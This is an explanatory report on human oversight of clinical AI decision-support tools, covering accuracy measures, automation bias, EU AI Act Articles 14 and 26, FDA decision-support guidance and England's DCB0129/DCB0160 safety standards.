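# Human Oversight of Clinical AI Decision Support: Technical and Organisational Measures

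## Clinical AI decision support and what it means to oversee it

Clinical AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, score, ranking or suggestion about a patient, using a model learned from past cases rather than rules written by developers. Hospitals use it to read scans, to estimate which patients are about to get worse and, more recently, to propose diagnoses. It makes mistakes, and hospitals mostly adopt it on the understanding that a clinician will catch them. This safeguard is called human oversight, which means that people monitor an AI system, evaluate its outputs and can intervene. How well it works depends on what kind of output the clinician gets, how often that output is wrong and what the clinician can do about it.

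### Four kinds of system

A detection aid marks places on an image. On a chest X-ray, it might draw a box round a spot that could be a lung nodule, and the radiologist then decides whether it is one. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, defined this type of device in an order in the Federal Register (2020). Under that definition, the device directs a clinician's attention to part of an image but does not replace a qualified radiologist's review, sort cases by urgency or recommend a diagnosis.

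A triage tool moves scans with a suspected urgent finding towards the top of the radiologist's list. Under the US regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, this software does not point to any location in the image or take any case off the list. The benefit varies, and faster reading shortens a patient's wait only if reading was causing the delay. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports the randomised LungIMPACT trial of 93,326 chest X-rays, in which the median wait for a follow-up CT scan was 53 days both with and without AI prioritisation.

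A risk score uses data in the patient's record to estimate how likely some event is, and triggers an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

A language model takes a description in words and answers the same way. A doctor might type that a patient has had a fever for a week and has a new heart murmur, and the model might reply that an infection of the heart valves is the most likely explanation, with reasons. Developers validate the other kinds of system on one narrow task, whereas a language model is general-purpose. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* cautions that its reliability may vary between clinical contexts. Its fluent, assured prose may also convey more confidence than the output deserves. *Augmentation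 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### How often the output is wrong

The usual accuracy measures can all be calculated from one small table. The table below is based on the error rates of a real triage tool that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, lists the tool's sensitivity as 94.2% and its specificity as 90.8%. The table uses rounded rates of 94% and 91% for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition.

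| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 94 | 81 | 175 |
| Software does not flag the patient | 6 | 819 | 825 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags (94 of 100, or 94%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (819 of 900, or 91%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition (94 of 175, or 54%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it (819 of 825, or 99.3%).

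Manufacturers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity, but a clinician looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the test set for the collapsed-lung tool, 139 of 619 images showed the condition, so about three in four flags would have been right. In the table, roughly one in two flags is right. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same software would flag about 98 people and be right about 9 of them.

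Sepsis is rare enough among hospital patients for this to matter. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a validation of the second version of the Epic model, 14.5% of alerts at one threshold were correct when the researchers counted each hospital stay once. When they counted every prediction separately, about 4% were correct, or some 24 false alerts for each true one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, also found low predictive value and a heavy alert burden, with large differences between institutions. A hospital therefore cannot determine its own false alarm rate from a study done elsewhere.

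### Two ways of relying too much

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It produces two kinds of error, for which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives the standard definitions. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, includes a scene in which a novice makes an error of omission, putting off reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had not flagged anything.

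In the table, the 81 false alarms are opportunities for errors of commission, and the 6 missed patients are opportunities for errors of omission. Omission seems harder to guard against, because there is no output to examine or disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, proposes on theoretical grounds that clinicians take the absence of an alert as active reassurance, and do so more readily the more they trust the system. That reassurance would be correct for 819 of the 825 patients without an alert, so the habit is quite reasonable, but it does not help clinicians identify the six missed patients.

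Clinicians can also trust alerts too little. After weeks of false alarms, a nurse may start dismissing alerts by reflex, which is known as alert fatigue, and miss a true one. This reflex is understandable when there are 24 false alerts for each true one.

### When the person sees the output

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. For example, a clinician receives an alert about a deteriorating patient and decides whether to examine or treat them. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts first and a person supervises, reviewing some cases afterwards. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, give the example of a model that starts outreach to patients under a fixed protocol, while clinical staff later review flagged or sampled cases. In autonomous operation,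 which they call "automated", the software carries out the task and refers only cases that meet preset criteria to a person. They cite a Utah programme that allows AI models to refill prescriptions as a sign of demand for autonomous operation. They think a human in the loop may permanently remain the right choice for many uses, and they do not treat the three arrangements as stages that a system should move through.

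These labels are harder to apply in clinical practice. A triage tool reorders the radiologist's list, but the radiologist still reads every scan, so there is a human in the loop for the diagnosis. However, nobody approves the new order before it takes effect, so an urgent scan that the tool wrongly leaves at the bottom has to wait.

A human in the loop can also be a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). It argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it ran on its own and design the oversight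 accordingly.

### One patient or many

A case-level check tests whether one output about one patient is right, while a system-level check uses many cases to test whether the system still performs as it should. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the same distinction but call the two real-time and systemic oversight. In one of their examples, software flags possible bleeding on head CT scans, and the radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags and interprets the images for each patient. Separately, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change in the model's performance over time. Ordinary changes can cause drift, including scanner upgrades, new imaging protocols and shifts in the patient population (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical AI in Radiology*).

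Checking individual cases carefully is not enough to monitor the system as a whole. Suppose the sensitivity of the software in the table falls from 94% to 84%. It now misses 16 patients in every 1,000 instead of 6, which is a serious failure. Yet 98.1% of unflagged patients are still free of the condition, compared with 99.3% before. A radiologist who sees one patient after another has almost no chance of noticing that difference, so somebody has to count the missed cases.

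The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes that organisations audit a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and record and analyse every override (a decision to reject or reverse the system's output). It also proposes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff who suspect a systemic fault halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

The counts can also mislead. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient never develops the complication, the record shows a high score and no event, as it would for a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a model can therefore appear to deteriorate while patient care is improving.

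### Meaningful and effective oversight

The EDPS distinguishes between "meaningful" and "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than being a formality. It is effective when that involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, in particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. For example, a radiologist who corrects a wrong report after the patient has had the wrong treatment has improved the decision, but too late to prevent the harm.

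The EDPS relies on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) for its account of what makes oversight effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only if they have the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that fit the role. To see why each of these four conditions is necessary, suppose a tool has scored a head scan as clear despite a small bleed, and four radiologists each lack a different condition.

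The first radiologist has no power to intervene. She sees the bleed and presses the override button, but the button only files a comment, and the emergency department still sees "no bleed". Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option.

Her colleague has a button that works, but he lacks information. His screen shows the score and a few selected images, none of which show the bleed, and he has never learned that the tool does badly on small bleeds. He therefore has no reason to doubt this output more than any other.

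A third radiologist sees the bleed, could correct the result and wants to, but gives way because her head of department reprimands people who overrule the software. She lacks what the EDPS calls agency. The EDPS describes a similar problem in Polish employment offices, where some managers discouraged or forbade staff to override a profiling algorithm. Instead of agency, Sterz and colleagues use a slightly different condition, "self-control", which means that a person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Their examples of people who lack it are those who are severely short of sleep, or whose monitoring job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

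The last radiologist lacks only the right intentions. The images are in front of him, the button works, and nobody would object, but he accepts the score without looking because he wants to clear his list before the end of the shift.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because a screening programme and a stroke unit need different amounts of each. They add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On that account, the first three radiologists are not responsible, or not fully responsible, for the missed bleed, even if their names are on the report. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a statement about legal liability.

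The two accounts define effective oversight differently, which matters for judging evidence. Sterz and colleagues call oversight effective when the person meets the four conditions, whereas the EDPS looks at outcomes. A hospital can inspect a button, a screen and a shift plan fairly easily, but someone has to measure whether fewer patients come to harm. From here on, effective oversight means oversight that in fact prevents or reduces harm.

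The four radiologists cannot supply most of what they lack themselves, and the EDPS states explicitly that the burden should not rest on the individual alone. Providers and deployers share it. Footnotes to the PDF edition of *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* define providers as organisations that develop the technology and make it available, and deployers as those that use a system under their own authority. For a medical device, the provider is usually the manufacturer, and the deployer is usually a hospital or a screening programme. The provider decides whether the override button has any effect and what the screen can show. The deployer decides how long the shifts are, how many scans each radiologist must read, and what happens to someone who disagrees with the software.

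## What the rules require of human oversight

Clinicians depend on providers and deployers for working controls, information and time to check. The rules on what those organisations must supply vary considerably between jurisdictions. A European Union law directly addresses human oversight, but the parts that matter most to hospitals do not apply until August 2028. In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software depends partly on whether a clinician can check it. England relies on two general safety standards for health software, whose current versions date from 2018.

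### Which clinical systems the EU law covers

The EU's AI Act reserves its main oversight duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical system is high-risk if it is a product under EU device law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a notified body to assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments. Most AI software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support needs this assessment and is therefore automatically high-risk. A narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk class.

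The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers published in June 2025, was regulators' first joint guidance on the AI Act and device law. According to OpenRegulatory's summary of that guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class under device law. Manufacturers can also fit the Act's requirements into their existing quality systems and technical documents, as long as they meet both laws in full. A notified body would then find the oversight measures for a device that reads scans in the same file as the rest of its safety evidence.

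A general-purpose language model is a harder case because its developer may not have intended it for medicine. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to suggest diagnoses could therefore become responsible for designing the oversight as well as carrying it out.

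### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, binds the provider. The wording here follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The Article does not define "effectively" or set a measure for it, but some designs would clearly fail. For example, if a triage tool reordered the radiologist's list without showing which scans it had moved, nobody could oversee the reordering.

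Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A radiologist who skims every scan that a detection aid has left unmarked is probably an example of such misuse, since any manufacturer could predict it. Oversight matters particularly where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

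Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For software that flags bleeding on head CT scans, a built-in measure might be a button that rejects the flag, and a measure for the deployer might be a rule that a radiologist reads every scan within an hour, flagged or not. The two types differ in who implements the measure, so they only partly match the division between technical and organisational measures. The provider has to identify the measure in either case, although it may know much less than the hospital about how the night shift works.

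Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table do not come from the Act.

| Article 14(4) | What the system must enable the overseer to do | Example for software that flags bleeding on head CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The radiologist knows that the software does badly on small bleeds, and can see that flags have doubled since a scanner upgrade |
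| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training materials warn that a scan without a flag may still show a bleed |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The radiologist knows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a bleed |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The radiologist reports a bleed that the software missed, and the emergency department sees the corrected result |
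| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A doctor switches the software off, and the reading list returns to order of arrival |

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and does not apply to hospital decision support. It prohibits the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers set no such requirement for a diagnosis.

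### What "enabled" leaves open

A provider complies with paragraph 4 by supplying a system that a suitable person could understand, question and stop. Compliance does not ensure that someone working at night with a backlog of scans will do so.

Article 14 would help two of the four radiologists who did not correct the missed bleed. Paragraph 4(d) requires a working override, and paragraph 4(a) is meant to ensure that the overseer can learn about the tool's weakness on small bleeds. The radiologist who deferred to her head of department lacked authority, which Article 26 requires the hospital to give her. But the one who accepted the score without looking already had everything Article 14 requires, because the system enabled him to check it.

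The Act's requirement on automation bias is even weaker. The provider must only enable people to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a clinician can be aware of it and still over-rely on the software. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, goes further than the Act and lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure.

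It is also unclear how an inspector would establish that oversight is effective. The obvious method is a checklist drawn from Article 14, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the manual lists the system's limitations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls this method straightforward but doubts that it would achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. The checklist could also grow without end, because one could always add another skill that the overseer needs or another limit on how long a person may monitor without a break. It is not clear how often anyone should repeat the assessment, or whether evidence of failure should trigger a new one. A more direct test, which Article 14 does not mention, would be to show clinicians wrong outputs and count how many they catch.

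### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and most of those concerning oversight are in its first five paragraphs. The wording of these paragraphs in the consolidated text matches the older copy in the European Commission's *Article 26*, so the Omnibus amendments of July 2026 did not change them.

Under paragraph 1, the hospital must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions require a radiologist to read every scan, a hospital that lets staff skip the unflagged ones is in breach. Vague instructions leave the hospital with much less to comply with.

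Paragraph 2 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This requirement comes closest to addressing the radiologist's working conditions, but it does not specify how much training is necessary or mention time, staffing or workload. One could argue that a radiologist with eighty scans to read before lunch lacks "necessary support", but a hospital could argue under the same wording that the support is sufficient.

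Paragraph 3 preserves the hospital's other legal duties and its freedom to organise its own staff and resources when it implements the provider's measures. Paragraph 4 requires the hospital to make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. A hospital that ran children's scans through software intended for adults would struggle to meet this requirement.

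Paragraph 5 requires the hospital to monitor how the system operates across cases. If the hospital has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

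These are firm duties, but they depend on someone noticing the problem. Hospitals must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", but the paragraph does not require them to count missed cases. Radiologists who read one scan at a time are unlikely to notice a fall in sensitivity, so a hospital could monitor in good faith and never find a reason to suspend use of the system. Paragraph 6 helps a little by requiring hospitals to keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months. The logs record what the software did, but the hospital would also need the patients' final diagnoses to find out how often it was wrong.

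Two further duties in the AI Act mostly do not apply to medical devices. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, and to describe in that assessment how they will implement human oversight. Both duties apply to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. If a scan reader is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the Act does not require a public hospital to describe its oversight of the tool in an impact assessment, and Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell the patient about it.

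### When the EU duties start and what could change them

Neither Article binds a hospital yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable when it was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. For devices this is a delay of one year. Articles 14 and 26 start together because the timetable treats the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter as a block, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are to assess compliance.

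Some older tools may not have to comply until later. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. That could matter to public hospitals, which often keep software for many years.

The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26(2) keeps its stricter wording, which requires overseers to have the necessary training. A second amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. This probably makes little difference to diagnostic software, which is usually a medical device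 in its own right rather than a component of one.

Trade associations had campaigned for manufacturers to deal with AI through device law alone, and the European Parliament backed them. According to MedTech Europe, one of those associations, the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. But the dispute continues, and the duties on devices could still shrink in two ways.

The Omnibus provides one of them by allowing the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own legislation already gives equivalent protection. In principle, these could include parts of Article 14, though the Commission would have to show that the level of protection does not fall.

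The other is the revision of the device regulations that the Commission proposed in December 2025 (COM(2025) 1023). It would move device law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as central to the reform. The AI Act applies to Section B products only to a limited extent, and Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warns that medical devices might then no longer be subject to the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 14 and 26. In mid-2026 the revision was still a proposal, and Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* advised manufacturers to read it alongside the new AI Act dates. Lawmakers may therefore still reduce the duties that hospitals are preparing to meet by August 2028,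 or move them into another law.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Manufacturers will want more detail than Article 14 gives, and European standards bodies are writing it. If the Commission accepts the finished standard as a harmonised one, providers that follow it can presume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The numbering of the draft standards has changed, which makes older guidance confusing. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, cited a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the title of that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with public comments open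 until 7 October 2026.

The table of contents that DIN has released suggests a more practical document than Article 14. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It also lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Another clause covers limits on the risk that may remain when a provider leaves oversight to the deployer, which may stop manufacturers from leaving every difficulty to hospital procedures. The most interesting heading is "Testing for automation bias", since Article 14 only requires awareness of this bias. The clause's usefulness depends on whether the final version requires a test with real users, and the draft may change after the public comments.

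### The US test: can the clinician review the basis?

US law approaches the matter from the other end. Congress decided in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, that some decision support software is not a medical device. The FDA explains how it reads that exemption in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

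1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
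4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the two resulting groups "device" and "non-device" decision support.

The fourth criterion concerns oversight, and the FDA recommends what a developer should disclose to meet it. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The developer should state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The developer should also identify the inputs and explain how to obtain them and what quality they need. It should describe in plain language the method behind the recommendations, the data it relied on and the results of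 validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits the patients on her ward. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, for example that the record of earlier antibiotics is missing.

Commercial secrecy does not excuse a developer from any of this. The FDA also wants developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid information overload, and it acknowledges that some may need usability testing to check whether they have succeeded. Developers may use other methods that serve the same purpose.

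Time-critical software fails the fourth criterion regardless of what information it provides. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside device regulation, but the FDA treats it as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert would probably fail for the same reason.

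Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the time-critical test from the third criterion to the fourth but still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. An analysis in the National Law Review adds that some of the old wording remains under the third criterion, perhaps by mistake, and that many healthcare settings could count as time-critical. A developer of software for a hospital ward, where urgency changes from hour to hour, therefore cannot be sure whether the decisions its software supports are time-critical.

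Image-reading AI fails the first criterion, which concerns the type of input. Because software must meet all four criteria, software that analyses a medical image is a device however well a clinician can review its output. This applies even to a detection aid that draws a box round a possible lung nodule, which is arguably among the easiest outputs to check because the radiologist can look at the same spot on the same image. Software that analyses a heart tracing or a continuous stream of glucose readings is also a device, whereas a single glucose result counts as medical information.

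Device rules can treat two programs differently even when they produce similar text. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings from a scan into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation can avoid device requirements, but software that itself finds the abnormalities on the image cannot. A program that is not a device can still use the results of an approved image reader, such as a count of the marks it has placed, as medical information.

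A language model that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could in principle stay outside regulation too. The FDA tolerates a single suggested diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other criteria. The model would still have to let the doctor review the basis for its suggestions. A fluent explanation may not be enough, because the FDA also expects a description of the data and validation behind the software, and a general-purpose model may not have been validated for the condition in question.

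The FDA's most detailed recommendations on reviewability concern software that it will not regulate as a device if the developer follows them. The agency therefore does not assess before sale whether doctors can actually review the software's recommendations. Software that fails the test becomes subject to device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Those requirements are set out in other documents, and the guidance has no equivalent of Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do. It also places no duties on hospitals. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, so the software stays exempt even if a doctor never opens the explanation.

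### England's paired safety standards

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it, such as NHS trusts, general practices and social care providers. Both cover health IT systems in general, including patient record systems and decision support.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documentation and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. An organisation that deploys the system must have robust processes for assessing and managing the risks of introducing and using it.

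Neither summary mentions human oversight of AI outputs, which would come in as a way of controlling a risk. Suppose a hospital's risk assessment for a bleed detector identifies missed bleeds as a hazard, and the hospital accepts this hazard because a radiologist reads every scan. The safety argument then depends partly on the radiologist's check, and somebody should ask how reliable that check is. This approach is sensible, and in one respect better than a list of abilities, because it starts from a particular harm in a particular hospital. But a hospital could also write "clinician reviews output" beside each hazard and do nothing more.

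NHS England's documents differ on whether the standards are legally binding. Its guide for adopters, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, and the matching guide for developers both call compliance "legally required". In the review documents, however, NHS England states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, a weaker duty than having to follow them. Parliament has since created stronger powers. A duty to comply with information standards came into force on 7 July 2025, and its extension to IT providers followed on 5 February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

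DCB0129 and DCB0160 are being revised. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address the new kinds of risk that AI brings. Between January and July 2025, it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and all found critical gaps, including in AI governance. They also thought that monitoring after a system goes live needed strengthening and that existing enforcement was insufficient. A public consultation ran until 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England has promised to report on the responses and propose an approach.

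### Product, hospital and clinician under each regime

| | EU AI Act | FDA guidance on decision support | DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A design that lets people understand, question, override and stop the system | Either a basis that clinicians can review, along with the other three criteria, or device regulation | Risk management, safety documentation and a clinical safety officer during development |
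| Hospital | Competent overseers with authority and support; monitoring, suspension and reporting | No duties | Processes for assessing and managing risk in deployment and use |
| Clinician | No direct duty to check; the hospital assigns the role | No duty; the software must leave room for the clinician's own judgement | No specific duty to check AI outputs |
| Position in October 2026 | Applies to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Final but non-binding guidance on a binding statute | In use, with a revision under way |

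A company that sells its bleed detector in all three places faces different rules in each. In Europe, it will have to give radiologists a working override by August 2028 and tell their hospitals which oversight measures to carry out. In the United States, the software is a device because it reads images, so making its output easier to check would not exempt it. In England, the company has to assess what happens when the detector misses a bleed, and each hospital has to make its own assessment of the risks of using it.

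EU law sets the most specific requirements for hospitals, and Article 26(2) is the only provision in the three regimes that requires an organisation to give the person doing the check both authority and support. None of the three specifies how carefully a clinician must examine an output or how long to spend on it. Professional rules and liability law apply to the clinician separately, usually after something has gone wrong.

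The regimes also share a gap, because a manufacturer or hospital could probably satisfy any of them without measuring how often its clinicians catch a wrong output. The FDA's remark that some developers may need usability testing comes close to calling for this measurement, and the European draft's clause on testing for automation bias may come closer, depending on its final wording.

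## Technical and organisational measures and how to tell them apart

Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals to take both technical and organisational measures, and a hospital that confuses the two is likely to fix the wrong problem. For example, radiologists may leave wrong outputs in place because the override button is in a submenu, in which case another training day will not help much, or because they have ninety seconds per scan, which a better button will not change.

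### What each kind consists of

A technical oversight measure is a feature of the software or its interface, such as an override button, a warning label or a log of past outputs. An organisational measure is a way that an organisation assigns, trains, schedules, authorises or supervises people, such as a night rota, a rule that a radiologist also reads unflagged scans, or written permission to switch the software off.

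Unclear cases can be tested by imagining that agency radiologists who know none of the local rules take over the whole department. Measures that would still operate are technical, and those that would stop are organisational. For example, the override button would still be on the screen, but nobody would know about the reading rule. The test only identifies the kind of measure, so a button that does nothing useful is still a technical measure.

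### How the EDPS sorts them

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) uses the same two headings and adds a third for the person who does the checking. Its lists are in the PDF edition.

The EDPS's list of organisational measures starts with working conditions, meaning stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours. Its cautionary example is social media moderators, who often work for subcontractors and have to judge flagged posts within seconds. The list also includes enough time for review, and the time needed depends on the question. Confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. Similarly, confirming a large collapsed lung presumably takes less time than ruling out a small one.

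Another item is institutional commitment, because staff will override a system only if they do not fear the consequences. The EDPS supports this with experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, on 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. This is reasonable evidence that an employer's priorities affect how staff check a system's recommendations, though none of the participants was making decisions about patients.

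The EDPS also wants organisations to stop using the overseer as a scapegoat. If a member of staff misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and why the procedures gave so little guidance. The last organisational measure is training, which should cover how the system works, examples of its failures, what the overseer is expected to do and how to regain control. It should also explain the purpose of the check, including whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm. In breast cancer screening, for example, a miss can be fatal.

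The technical list is shorter and contains only explainability and interface design. A system can be explainable because its model is simple enough to follow, such as a decision tree that works through a series of tests. Or a separate method can generate an explanation of a complex model's output, although the EDPS warns that such explanations sometimes increase over-reliance. The interface should be clear without oversimplifying, avoid overloading people and hand over control early enough for them to react. The colour of a result can also encourage someone to accept it too quickly.

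The third group, the operator's profile, consists of expertise and the right intentions, which are qualities of a person rather than measures. A hospital can influence these qualities through organisational measures, such as choosing whom it hires, training them and dropping targets that reward speed. The EDPS says that time pressure and cost limits shape what operators intend. The profile is therefore better understood as an intended result of organisational measures. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* also uses three groups, dividing oversight design into technical aspects, individual factors and environmental conditions.

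Some of the EDPS's suggestions appear on neither list because they combine technical and organisational measures. One is the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews a decision. The hospital has to put a second radiologist on the rota, which is an organisational measure. For the second radiologist to judge the scan independently, the software also has to hide the first one's opinion, which is a technical measure.

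### Kind, responsible party and timing

What a measure consists of, who carries it out, and when someone settles its details vary independently. People often mix up these three questions by using "technical measure" to mean whatever the manufacturer builds before the sale.

| Measure | Kind | Who carries it out | When someone settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override button | Technical | Manufacturer | Before sale |
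| Alert threshold | Technical | Hospital | At installation, and at each later adjustment |
| Retraining the model after its performance drifts | Technical | Manufacturer | During use |
| Course on the software's weak points | Organisational | Manufacturer | Before staff start using it |
| Night rota | Organisational | Hospital | Every few weeks |

Article 14(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, divides measures only by who implements them. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical measures too, so a hospital cannot assume that the manufacturer is responsible for all of them.

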